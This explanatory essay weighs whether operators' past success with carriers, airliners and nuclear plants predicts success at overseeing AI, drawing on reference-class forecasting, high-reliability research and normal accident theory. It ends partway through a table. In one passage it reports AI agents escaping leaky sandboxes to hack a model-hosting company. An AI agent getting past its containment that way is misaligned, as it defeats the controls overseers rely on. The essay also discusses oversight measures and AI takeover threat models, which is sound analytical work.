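# Do past cases of operators mastering complex systems predict success at AI oversight?

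## The argument and the terms it uses

An operator is a person who runs or supervises a technical system and can intervene while it works, such as a pilot, a reactor controller or an officer on the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. Operators had serious trouble with carriers, airliners and nuclear plants at first, but later reduced serious accidents to a low level. Some observers infer that people will likewise learn to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). AI oversight means watching what an AI system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it. Other observers reject the inference, either because they find the history less reassuring than it looks or because they think AI differs from those machines in ways that mattered to that success.

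The argument runs as follows:

1. Operators once struggled with other complex systems, such as aircraft carriers, airliners and nuclear plants.
2. They came to run those systems safely.
3. AI is another complex system.
4. So operators will probably learn to oversee AI.

Because the conclusion is qualified by "probably", a single counterexample does not refute it. The argument also needs a premise missing from the four lines, that AI resembles the earlier systems in whatever made it possible for operators to learn them.

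Published versions of the argument are looser. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared worrying now about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, in a short passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He expected engineers to make AI safe by iterative refinement, "as with every new technology". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the argument much more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Before the Industrial Revolution, most work was manual labour, and as machines took that over, people invented many ways of operating and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI. They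 offer this as their median outcome and exclude military AI from it.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack critic oliviahelens objects to the essay's inference from "impacts arrive gradually" to continuity with past technologies, and then to AI being normal. This objection concerns the missing premise, since a technology can spread slowly and still differ from its predecessors in how hard it is to control.

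### Supervisory control and oversight

Much of the argument's appeal comes from work that people already do. In supervisory control, a machine performs the task, and a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. With cruise control, for example, the car works the throttle, while the driver picks a speed, watches the road and the speedometer, and brakes when a lorry pulls out. Nobody supervises the fuel injectors because they act too quickly, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Engineers therefore fix the injectors' limits in advance.

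A modern factory divides the work in a similar way. Machines do most of the assembly, while workers program the robots, watch the line, check quality and coordinate the response when equipment breaks down. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in nuclear plants, where narrow automatic tools handle tasks that need superhuman speed and people keep control of the plant as a whole.

Research on this kind of work began in the late 1970s, when Tom Sheridan and William Verplank studied partly autonomous undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of human control over them. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, recounts that history and adds two cases that show why a supervisor has to know when to doubt the instruments as well as how to read them. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, faulty level indicators misled operators while a distillation tower overfilled. In 1983 the Soviet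 officer Stanislav Petrov saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false.

Oversight and operation overlap, but an operator aims to get the task done, while an overseer aims to keep its risk acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as separate layers and gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. In the task layer, the AI tool highlights suspect regions, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the flags and makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

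One person can do both jobs, as the driver does, and writers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation. They use "oversight" mostly for policy and for review after the fact, though they also include an active form, in which a person monitors in real time. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is part of the system's control if managers treat the line and the inspector as one system, but oversees the line if they treat them as two.

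Premise 2 is about running systems, while the conclusion is about overseeing them. A crew that lands an airliner by hand in a crosswind shows skill at operation, which is weak evidence about oversight. A crew that notices its autopilot is about to do the wrong thing gives much better evidence. Gaube and colleagues also grade effective oversight by how much it demands of the person. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad output and decide whether to override it. In the most demanding form, which they call synergy, the person relies on the machine when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, so that the pair can outperform either alone. A long record of good handovers would not show that people can detect errors or achieve synergy.

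However, the conclusion does not require a person to approve everything an AI system does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that arrangement extreme and say it tends to turn the human into a rubber stamp. They put more weight on audits, on monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and on devices that halt a system automatically at a set threshold. These measures still require someone who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood doubt that such a person always exists, because even the developers of a complex program often do not understand the effects when a language model changes the program's code.

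### Why forecasters use a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to estimate how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook was never used.

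The team based its own estimates on the plan, the people and the progress so far, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the inside view. The expert's second answer used the outside view, which means ignoring such details and looking at how similar cases turned out. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the particular case. He calls the accuracy of the expert's forecast a fluke, but argues more generally that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

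Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that Britain's transport department and treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Planners had reason to want it, because cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years of data. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues reviewed had used a reference class.

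Supporters of the operator argument can draw on this work. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect past outcomes. Someone who insists that AI is unprecedented may be making that mistake. But the method was developed to correct optimism, and here it supports the optimists, which is a reason to be careful about who chose the reference class. Two weaknesses that Flyvbjerg identifies in the method also apply to AI. A forecast from precedent can miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and a suitable reference class is harder to find for a new technology.

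### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg's own figures show the difficulty of choosing a reference class. Rail projects in his data cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, and bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more. A rail tunnel belongs to both classes, so a planner who has budgeted 1 billion for one gets a forecast of about 1.45 billion from the first class and 1.34 billion from the second. The planner could use only past rail tunnels, but a narrower class has fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the planned tunnel.

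The probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Many of them treat it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek, whose work *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* cites as a modern treatment, argues that versions of the other main theories have the same problem, including versions of the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. He argues that the versions that avoid it leave it unclear why anyone should use probability to guide a decision.

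Hájek then splits the problem in two. The metaphysical part is what the probability of an event really is. He dissolves it by denying that an event has a probability on its own. For him, the basic notion is the probability of A given B, written P(A | B), so different choices of B give different answers without contradiction. The epistemological part is which B a person should use when forming a belief or making a decision. Hájek concedes that this part remains.

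Suppose A is "operators learn to oversee it well". B might be "it is a hazardous technology that is still in wide use", which leaves out the technologies people abandoned, "it is a weapon whose crew has seconds to decide", or "it is a project that nobody can repeat after a failure". AI arguably fits parts of all three descriptions, and probability theory doesn't determine which one to use. A forecaster has to argue that certain features matter for how operators learn, which is the kind of inside-view work the method was supposed to replace.

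Writers on AI differ on which past cases are comparable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) includes a comparison with nuclear technology because both can cause irreversible catastrophes, but it says a major difference is that AI spreads far more easily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, repeats a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one and that its historical record may be biased. Formal methods also require such choices. The researcher Tom Davidson uses the record of past attempts at transformative technologies to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his model includes a setting for what counts as an independent attempt.

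*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. The tools could help with a question such as how often hospital staff catch errors by diagnostic software, but whether humanity as a whole will succeed at overseeing AI is an individual case.

### Three meanings of success

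"Came to run those systems safely" can mean at least three things. It can mean that accidents were rare once operators had gained experience, or that they were rare overall, including the years when operators were still learning. It can also mean that there was no irretrievable failure, one that leaves no chance to correct the system and try again.

LeCun's short passage separates these claims better than most statements of the argument. He expects AI to become reliable, as jetliners did. He grants that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but asserts that they will not wipe out humanity. The history of aviation supports his expectation about reliability and illustrates his point about harm, since airliners became very safe after many fatal crashes. It gives little support to his claim about extinction. No air crash could have ended aviation, let alone humanity,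 so that history provides no evidence of how often people avoid a failure of that size while they are still learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, focuses on irretrievable failures in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut the radio link NASA needed to send a fix, and NASA never regained contact. The loss was irretrievable for the mission but not for space exploration, because NASA could still build other probes. Yudkowsky claims that a failure with superintelligent systems could be irretrievable for everyone.

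He also rejects the reply that developers get many tries because they build many AI systems. He argues that being able to recover from small errors does not mean being able to recover from the failure of the whole project. A shoe company can make many bad shoes and improve each time, but its founders usually get only one attempt at the company.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the meanings can differ. Let p₁ be the chance of an irretrievable failure in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose the yearly chance starts at 2 percent and falls smoothly, halving every five years. After 30 years it is about 0.03 percent, which is a large improvement. But the chance that the failure happens at some point is still about 14 percent, and most of that risk falls in the first decade. Operators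 would have learned as premise 2 describes, but the argument would still give poor grounds for confidence about the most important outcome, whether an irretrievable failure occurs.

### Where the positions part

Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun expect operators to adapt, as they have in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Followers of the sociologist Charles Perrow argue that the structure of some systems makes certain accidents unavoidable in the long run, however well operators are trained. Perrow called these normal accidents. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that AI is unlike anything operators have mastered, because a sufficiently capable system could cause a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it.

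Part of the dispute is historical. People disagree about what made aircraft carriers, airliners and nuclear plants safer, why trained air-defence crews still shot down the wrong aircraft, why pilots lost track of what their automation was doing, and how to count such failures alongside the successes. The rest of the dispute is about whether operators can learn as fast as AI changes, whether they can come to understand an AI system as they understand a machine, and how well people oversee AI today.

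When failure is irretrievable, much depends on how far experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Lawfare lists among the questions they leave unsettled what will happen before the first superhuman AI system, which is when operators would have to do their learning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay writes that both sides accept that there will be a first critical try but disagree about how much earlier experiments will help with it, which the essay's arguments do not measure.

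## The case that operators will adapt

Anyone who infers future success from past success must explain why people mastered the earlier machines. LeCun credits repeated engineering refinement. Narayanan and Kapoor credit limits on what machines can do and penalties for firms that control them badly. A group of Berkeley researchers credits the way certain organisations work. These explanations can support one another, but they conflict in places.

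### Refinement in place of theory

LeCun compares AI with the turbojet to argue that engineers learn how to make a technology safe as they develop it. In a post that Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, he imagines someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers over oceans at near the speed of sound. Engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. He writes that jets became safe through decades of careful engineering, not "some sort of magical recipe for safety".

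In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun uses aviation to answer Yudkowsky, whom he takes to be warning that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw would escape control as soon as someone switched it on. LeCun replies that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he says, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He adds that engineers have not begun to solve this problem for superintelligent AI because they do not yet have a good design for it. TIME's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safe.

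LeCun is right that much safety knowledge depends on a particular design, since nobody can write an inspection schedule for turbine blades before the blades exist. But he also assumes that developers will be able to test AI in steps small enough for people to survive the failures. The history of jets is no guide to that, because no crash could have ended aviation.

LeCun's own proposal for safe AI relies less on refinement than the comparison suggests. He would hard-wire objectives into a system so that it "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails, which means choosing a safety principle before the machine exists. But he likens writing guardrails to writing laws, which legislators amend when people find loopholes, and he presumably expects engineers to amend guardrails in the same way.

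In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that machines will at some point match human intelligence in every domain. But he expects scientists to direct AI for a long time, roughly as an adviser directs a PhD student. Even if the systems are better at research than the scientists, he says, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools for their own ends. The comparison supports the modest point that a person can direct work without being the best at it. But his reason is about what people want from AI, and an overseer also needs a way to check whether the work is sound.

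Yann LeCun compared AI to jets again in Seoul in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. LeCun argued that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot appear suddenly.

That month LeCun also discussed recent failures. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction.) LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This fits his theory, since engineers can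 repair a leaky sandbox and build the next one better. But he also said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the people now refining AI are not yet doing the careful engineering that he credits with making jets safe.

### Control without approving every action

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain more fully what control would involve. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and then that power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, but they want to intervene at the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They contrast this with alignment research, which tries to make even a very powerful system act in people's interests.

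Most of their methods come from older fields. An invented case shows how the methods fit together. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers:

- Under least privilege, a rule from cybersecurity, the agent gets only the access its task requires. It can read invoices and queue payments, but it cannot change a supplier's bank details.
- A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something breaks. If the supplier database goes offline, no money leaves.
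- A circuit breaker halts everything at a set threshold, such as a daily total. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- Reversible actions leave time for correction, so each payment waits a day before it becomes final.
- Monitoring sends unusual payments to a person, and periodic audits check a sample of the rest.

A clerk might look at only a few payments a day and still stay in charge. But the company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous and where to set the thresholds, and the agent must have no way around the barriers. This kind of barrier failed in the Hugging Face incident.

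Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a nuclear plant to answer the objection that slow humans cannot control fast machines. The example works because the automatic tools in a reactor have narrow jobs, so engineers can specify what each one should do. Many AI agents, however, have broad jobs, and people use them because nobody has specified every step. For these agents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest controls such as simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones, and agents that learn when to refer a decision to a person.

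They expect a less safe product to win the market wherever human approval of every action does not become a rubber stamp, because the approvals remove much of the benefit of automation. This seems to conflict with their prediction that market forces will do most to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Both claims can be true if customers notice frequent errors but not a smaller safety margin. Markets would then do much to prevent everyday mistakes but little to prevent rare disasters.

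Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about markets comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, had the best safety record and led the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results. But the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, and they say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, a penalty imposed by a regulator. They also list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, in which competition eroded safety until regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents.

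Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. People can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, but researchers still dispute which harms come from recommendation algorithms, so companies have faced little penalty for them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The company will know within a day if the supplier-paying agent empties an account, but nobody might notice if it slightly favours one supplier for years.

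They also admit that a company could be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", in which case later bankruptcy would be little consolation. They treat that mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. They exclude military AI because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. As a result, their forecast doesn't have to account for air-defence crews, who provide some of the best-known cases of failed supervision.

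### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on how far AI will surpass people. They argue that AI is much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think that in many others, chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit.

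They name two such tasks so that others can check their claim. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

By late 2026, AI systems were roughly as good at forecasting as superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. The Forecasting Research Institute's July report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute notes that its results are more consistent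 with parity than with AI outperforming superforecasters.

It also extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions that were last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

A live contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest series in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions on the platform Metaculus. A negative score means the bot team did worse than the professionals.

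| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---:|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind.

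So the prediction about forecasting has held as worded, since AI has not clearly beaten trained teams. But we would see parity at this point whether or not the reasoning behind the prediction is right. If people already forecast nearly as well as chance allows, the bots should stall at about the human level; otherwise, they should soon pull ahead.

The tests also omit conditional forecasting, which overseers often need to do. For example, an overseer may need to predict what will happen to a hospital's error rate if an AI agent gets permission to change prescriptions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions, but the experts he consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones.

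The prediction about persuasion is harder to test than the one about forecasting, and results about forecasting do not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People donate to charity anyway, so neither task shows that AI can talk someone into doing something dangerous. Testing that would require putting participants at real risk, which limits what researchers can ethically try.

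### The Berkeley field studies

LeCun explains how a machine improves and Narayanan and Kapoor explain how a firm might restrain it, while research on high-reliability organisations concerns the people who run hazardous machines every day. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began this research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and the organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that they were troubled by disasters with organisational causes, such as the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant. Perrow had recently argued that accidents are normal in some complex systems. The Berkeley group instead studied organisations that could fail disastrously but had not.

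The researchers studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations concluded that they faced the same challenges. The researchers relied on intensive case studies because they did not yet know what to ask in questionnaires or formal interviews.

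They found that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work but passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of rank, in emergencies and at busy times. Managers left operational choices to people close to the work, watched, and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong. This resembles the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor propose for AI, except that the managers were supervising people, whose training they could oversee and whose explanations they could question.

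In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five practices. The computer scientist Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains them for readers who build AI:

- Preoccupation with failure means looking for trouble before it causes harm. Staff report every mistake, study near misses and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough. On carriers, a "buddy system" has a second crew member watch what the first one does.
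- Reluctance to simplify means keeping several explanations open. A normal reading on a gauge can mean a normal tank or a broken gauge, as at the Texas City refinery. Reliable organisations rotate jobs, hire people with unusual training and hold adversarial reviews so that someone will raise the second possibility.
- Sensitivity to operations means that a small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether known inputs explain it. Carriers supported such awareness with twenty communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones.
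- Commitment to resilience means practising for surprises. In a drill, for example, people form a new team on the spot and combine familiar procedures in a new way to handle a problem that no manual covers.
- Under-specification of structures means that the organisation chart does not decide who may act. Any member of a crew can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of an anomaly spread widely in the hope of reaching someone who understands it.

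These practices give the optimists support that LeCun's comparison cannot, because his comparison relies on trial and error. Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation include a reluctance to learn its main task that way, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". Carriers and reactors are therefore better precedents than early airliners for AI systems whose failures would be intolerable. They show that an organisation can learn a good deal from near misses, drills and small anomalies without first having a disaster.

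The evidence has limits, most of which Roberts acknowledges. Researchers usually choose organisations they already consider reliable. Without a comparison group of organisations that failed, they cannot tell how much the practices reduce accidents. The original team also knew little about how its three organisations had developed, except that each took many years to reach the standard the team observed. Air traffic control, for instance, began in the 1930s with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and controllers had no direct radio link to aircraft.

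Some of the observed habits may have served no purpose. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an American artillery crew just before the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody could say why. A veteran of the previous war recognised that the soldier was going through the motions of holding the horses, which the crew no longer used. An AI company that copied a carrier's routines would have trouble telling which ones prevent accidents and which are left over from earlier conditions.

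### Dietterich's condition

Dietterich applies the research to AI. He argues that because a human organisation deploys every AI system, the people and the system must together achieve high reliability wherever an error could be catastrophic. If they cannot, he says, nobody should deploy the AI.

Dietterich illustrates the condition with face recognition. Across 15 public events, a system used by the South Wales police correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich still thinks a police force could use such a system reliably if officers checked every alarm, looked for patterns in the errors and kept the list of warrants accurate. He contrasts this with a proposal to put face recognition, which could be the same software, in the body cameras of American police. An officer confronting someone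 who may be armed has no time to check an alarm, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine any organisation that could solve that problem.

He also wants AI designed to support the five practices. Several different models should examine the same problem, so that one model's mistake does not decide the outcome. A system should detect when a problem is outside its expertise and send it to the right person. More controversially, he wants AI to monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations. This would add a check on tired or arrogant supervisors, but it would also give the AI authority over the people who are supposed to oversee it. Someone would still have to judge whether its halts were justified.

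Under Dietterich's condition, the forecast depends on how many organisations that use AI can meet it. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has since asked for something similar from the companies that build AI. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. LeCun sees the recent agent incidents as preventable errors and therefore no cause for concern, but under Dietterich's condition a preventable error still counts against deployment if the organisation responsible cannot reliably prevent another.

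## The case that some systems outrun their operators

Dietterich's condition assumes that some organisations can reach high reliability with a dangerous technology. Perrow thought no organisation can do this with certain systems, because their accidents come from the way the parts connect. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

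### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so engineers add alarms and backups, which deal with most single failures. Occasionally, however, two or more small failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and training did not cover. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident, as distinct from the far more common component failure accident, which people could have prevented. He uses "normal" to mean that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are frequent.

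Two properties make a system prone to them. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can show up in the other. An assembly line is linear by comparison, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

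The other property is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two dimensions:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
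| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why. A university often surprises its staff, but they usually have time to respond. In systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, operators face events they do not understand and have no time to work them out.

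Those systems also need two incompatible kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires local discretion, because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow considers it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide both. The Berkeley researchers saw organisations do it by letting authority pass to whoever had the relevant expertise. This works only if someone notices in time that an emergency has begun.

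A collision at sea shows how such an accident can unfold. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and struck an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes what led to it:

1. About an hour earlier, the commander switched the navigation system to its backup mode. He had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions, but it removed built-in safeguards.
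2. In backup mode, crew in different parts of the ship could take over the steering. They could also transfer control of each of the two propellers separately.
3. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The display was so crowded that they ignored its alerts.
4. The ship made its turn in one of the world's busiest waterways, where a single wrong move could cause a collision.

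The Navy's report found that the software had worked flawlessly. In Perrow's terms, the shared controls made the system complex, and the traffic made it tightly coupled.

Perrow concluded that people should abandon, shrink or redesign systems of this kind if an accident could be catastrophic. But he grants that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. Jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and air traffic control gained slack once separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. He allows that nuclear plants may follow. His theory is therefore compatible with a history of growing safety, but it explains that history by changes in the systems themselves. On this view, a forecast about AI oversight should depend less on how skilled the overseers become than on whether developers will accept simpler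 and slower systems. They may not, because, as Perrow notes, complexity and tight coupling often make a system more efficient.

### Near misses in the nuclear arsenal

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he describes three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorisation. On 28 October, the air defence command was told that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because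 a radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack.

The military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and it repeated the accident-prone operations during an alert in 1973. In 1979, training data in the warning computers again produced reports of a Soviet attack. Ding mentions that false alarm as a hard-to-predict coincidence, but a test tape had already caused a similar one 17 years earlier.

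Sagan's explanation is that people inside an organisation have conflicting interests. Senior leaders gain by blaming an operator because it clears them of responsibility and usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report mistakes. At Malmstrom, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. The carriers that the Berkeley group studied relied on people reporting their own errors, which this kind of blame discourages.

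No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a reader can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or robust defences. One way to decide is to ask what ended each incident. In the Tampa case, no safeguard caught the error, and officers discovered it only when the expected explosion did not happen. Perrow makes a similar point about chemical plants. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but conditions such as wind and nearby population were different. A record without catastrophes may therefore owe a good deal to chance.

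### When a backup adds risk

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is redundancy, meaning extra parts or people that can take over when one fails. Sagan argues that redundancy can make a system less safe. In the late 1950s the United States built radars at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar link went dead, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun, so the military installed bomb alarms at the base. The Strategic Air Command also wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed and a weapon had detonated, commanders would have received false confirmation of a Soviet attack. One such bomber did crash near Thule in 1968 with four bombs on board, as *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* recounts, though none produced a nuclear explosion.

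In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Part of the core melted. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the accident duplicated almost every key aspect of a partial meltdown in California seven years earlier.

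Sagan explains the arithmetic with jet engines in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* excerpts. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures take out every engine. Suppose, to make the numbers easy to follow, that each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight and that an aircraft can fly on one. If q is the chance that an engine fails, c is the share of failures that destroy all the engines, and n is the number of engines, the chance of losing all power is

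1 − (1 − cq)ⁿ + ((1 − c)q)ⁿ.

The last term is the chance that every engine simply stops. The rest is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively.

| Engines | Chance of losing all power if failures are independent | Chance if 40% of failures destroy every engine |
|---:|---:|---:|
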